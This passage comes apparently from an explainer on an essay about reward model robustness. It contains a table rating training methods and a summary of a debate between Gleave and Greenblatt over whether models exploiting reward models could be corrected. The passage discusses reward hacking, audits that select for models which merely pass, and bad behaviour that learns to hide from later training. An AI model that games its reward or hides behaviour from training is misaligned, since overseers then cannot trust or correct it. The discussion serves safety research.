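|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Training on feedback from AI that helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
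| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An audit seems safer because its result does not feed directly into training. That protection weakens if developers adjust the training after a failed audit and try again, since repeated attempts select for models that pass.

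In the forum discussion of the essay, Greenblatt disputed the argument. He argued that the reward model only has to be accurate on the answers the main model currently gives. If people keep rating new answers, they will notice an exploit and mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. Poor robustness then means developers need more human ratings, but larger models seemed to need fewer. He expected an exploited reward model to make the product less useful, which companies have strong reason to fix, and he saw no clear way for this to lead to disaster.

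Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary training with human ratings, but thought it might take an impractical number of ratings if people had to correct most exploits one by one. Adversarial training already works by repeated correction, and it leaves models vulnerable. He expected the problem to grow when developers train a model to do things that no person can demonstrate, because that takes much longer training and fresh ratings are expensive. He also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the model, and that later training would teach that part to hide instead of removing it.

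They came closest to agreement on remedies. Gleave considered full robustness largely intractable and was most excited by methods that do not need it. One such method is to return the main model to an earlier version whenever people correct the reward model, so that the main model keeps nothing it learned from the exploit. This takes more training and still relies on people recognising a bad answer. When the work is too complex for people to judge, Gleave suggested that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" to inputs designed to fool it. Detecting such inputs was far from solved, but he thought it might be much easier than judging them all correctly.
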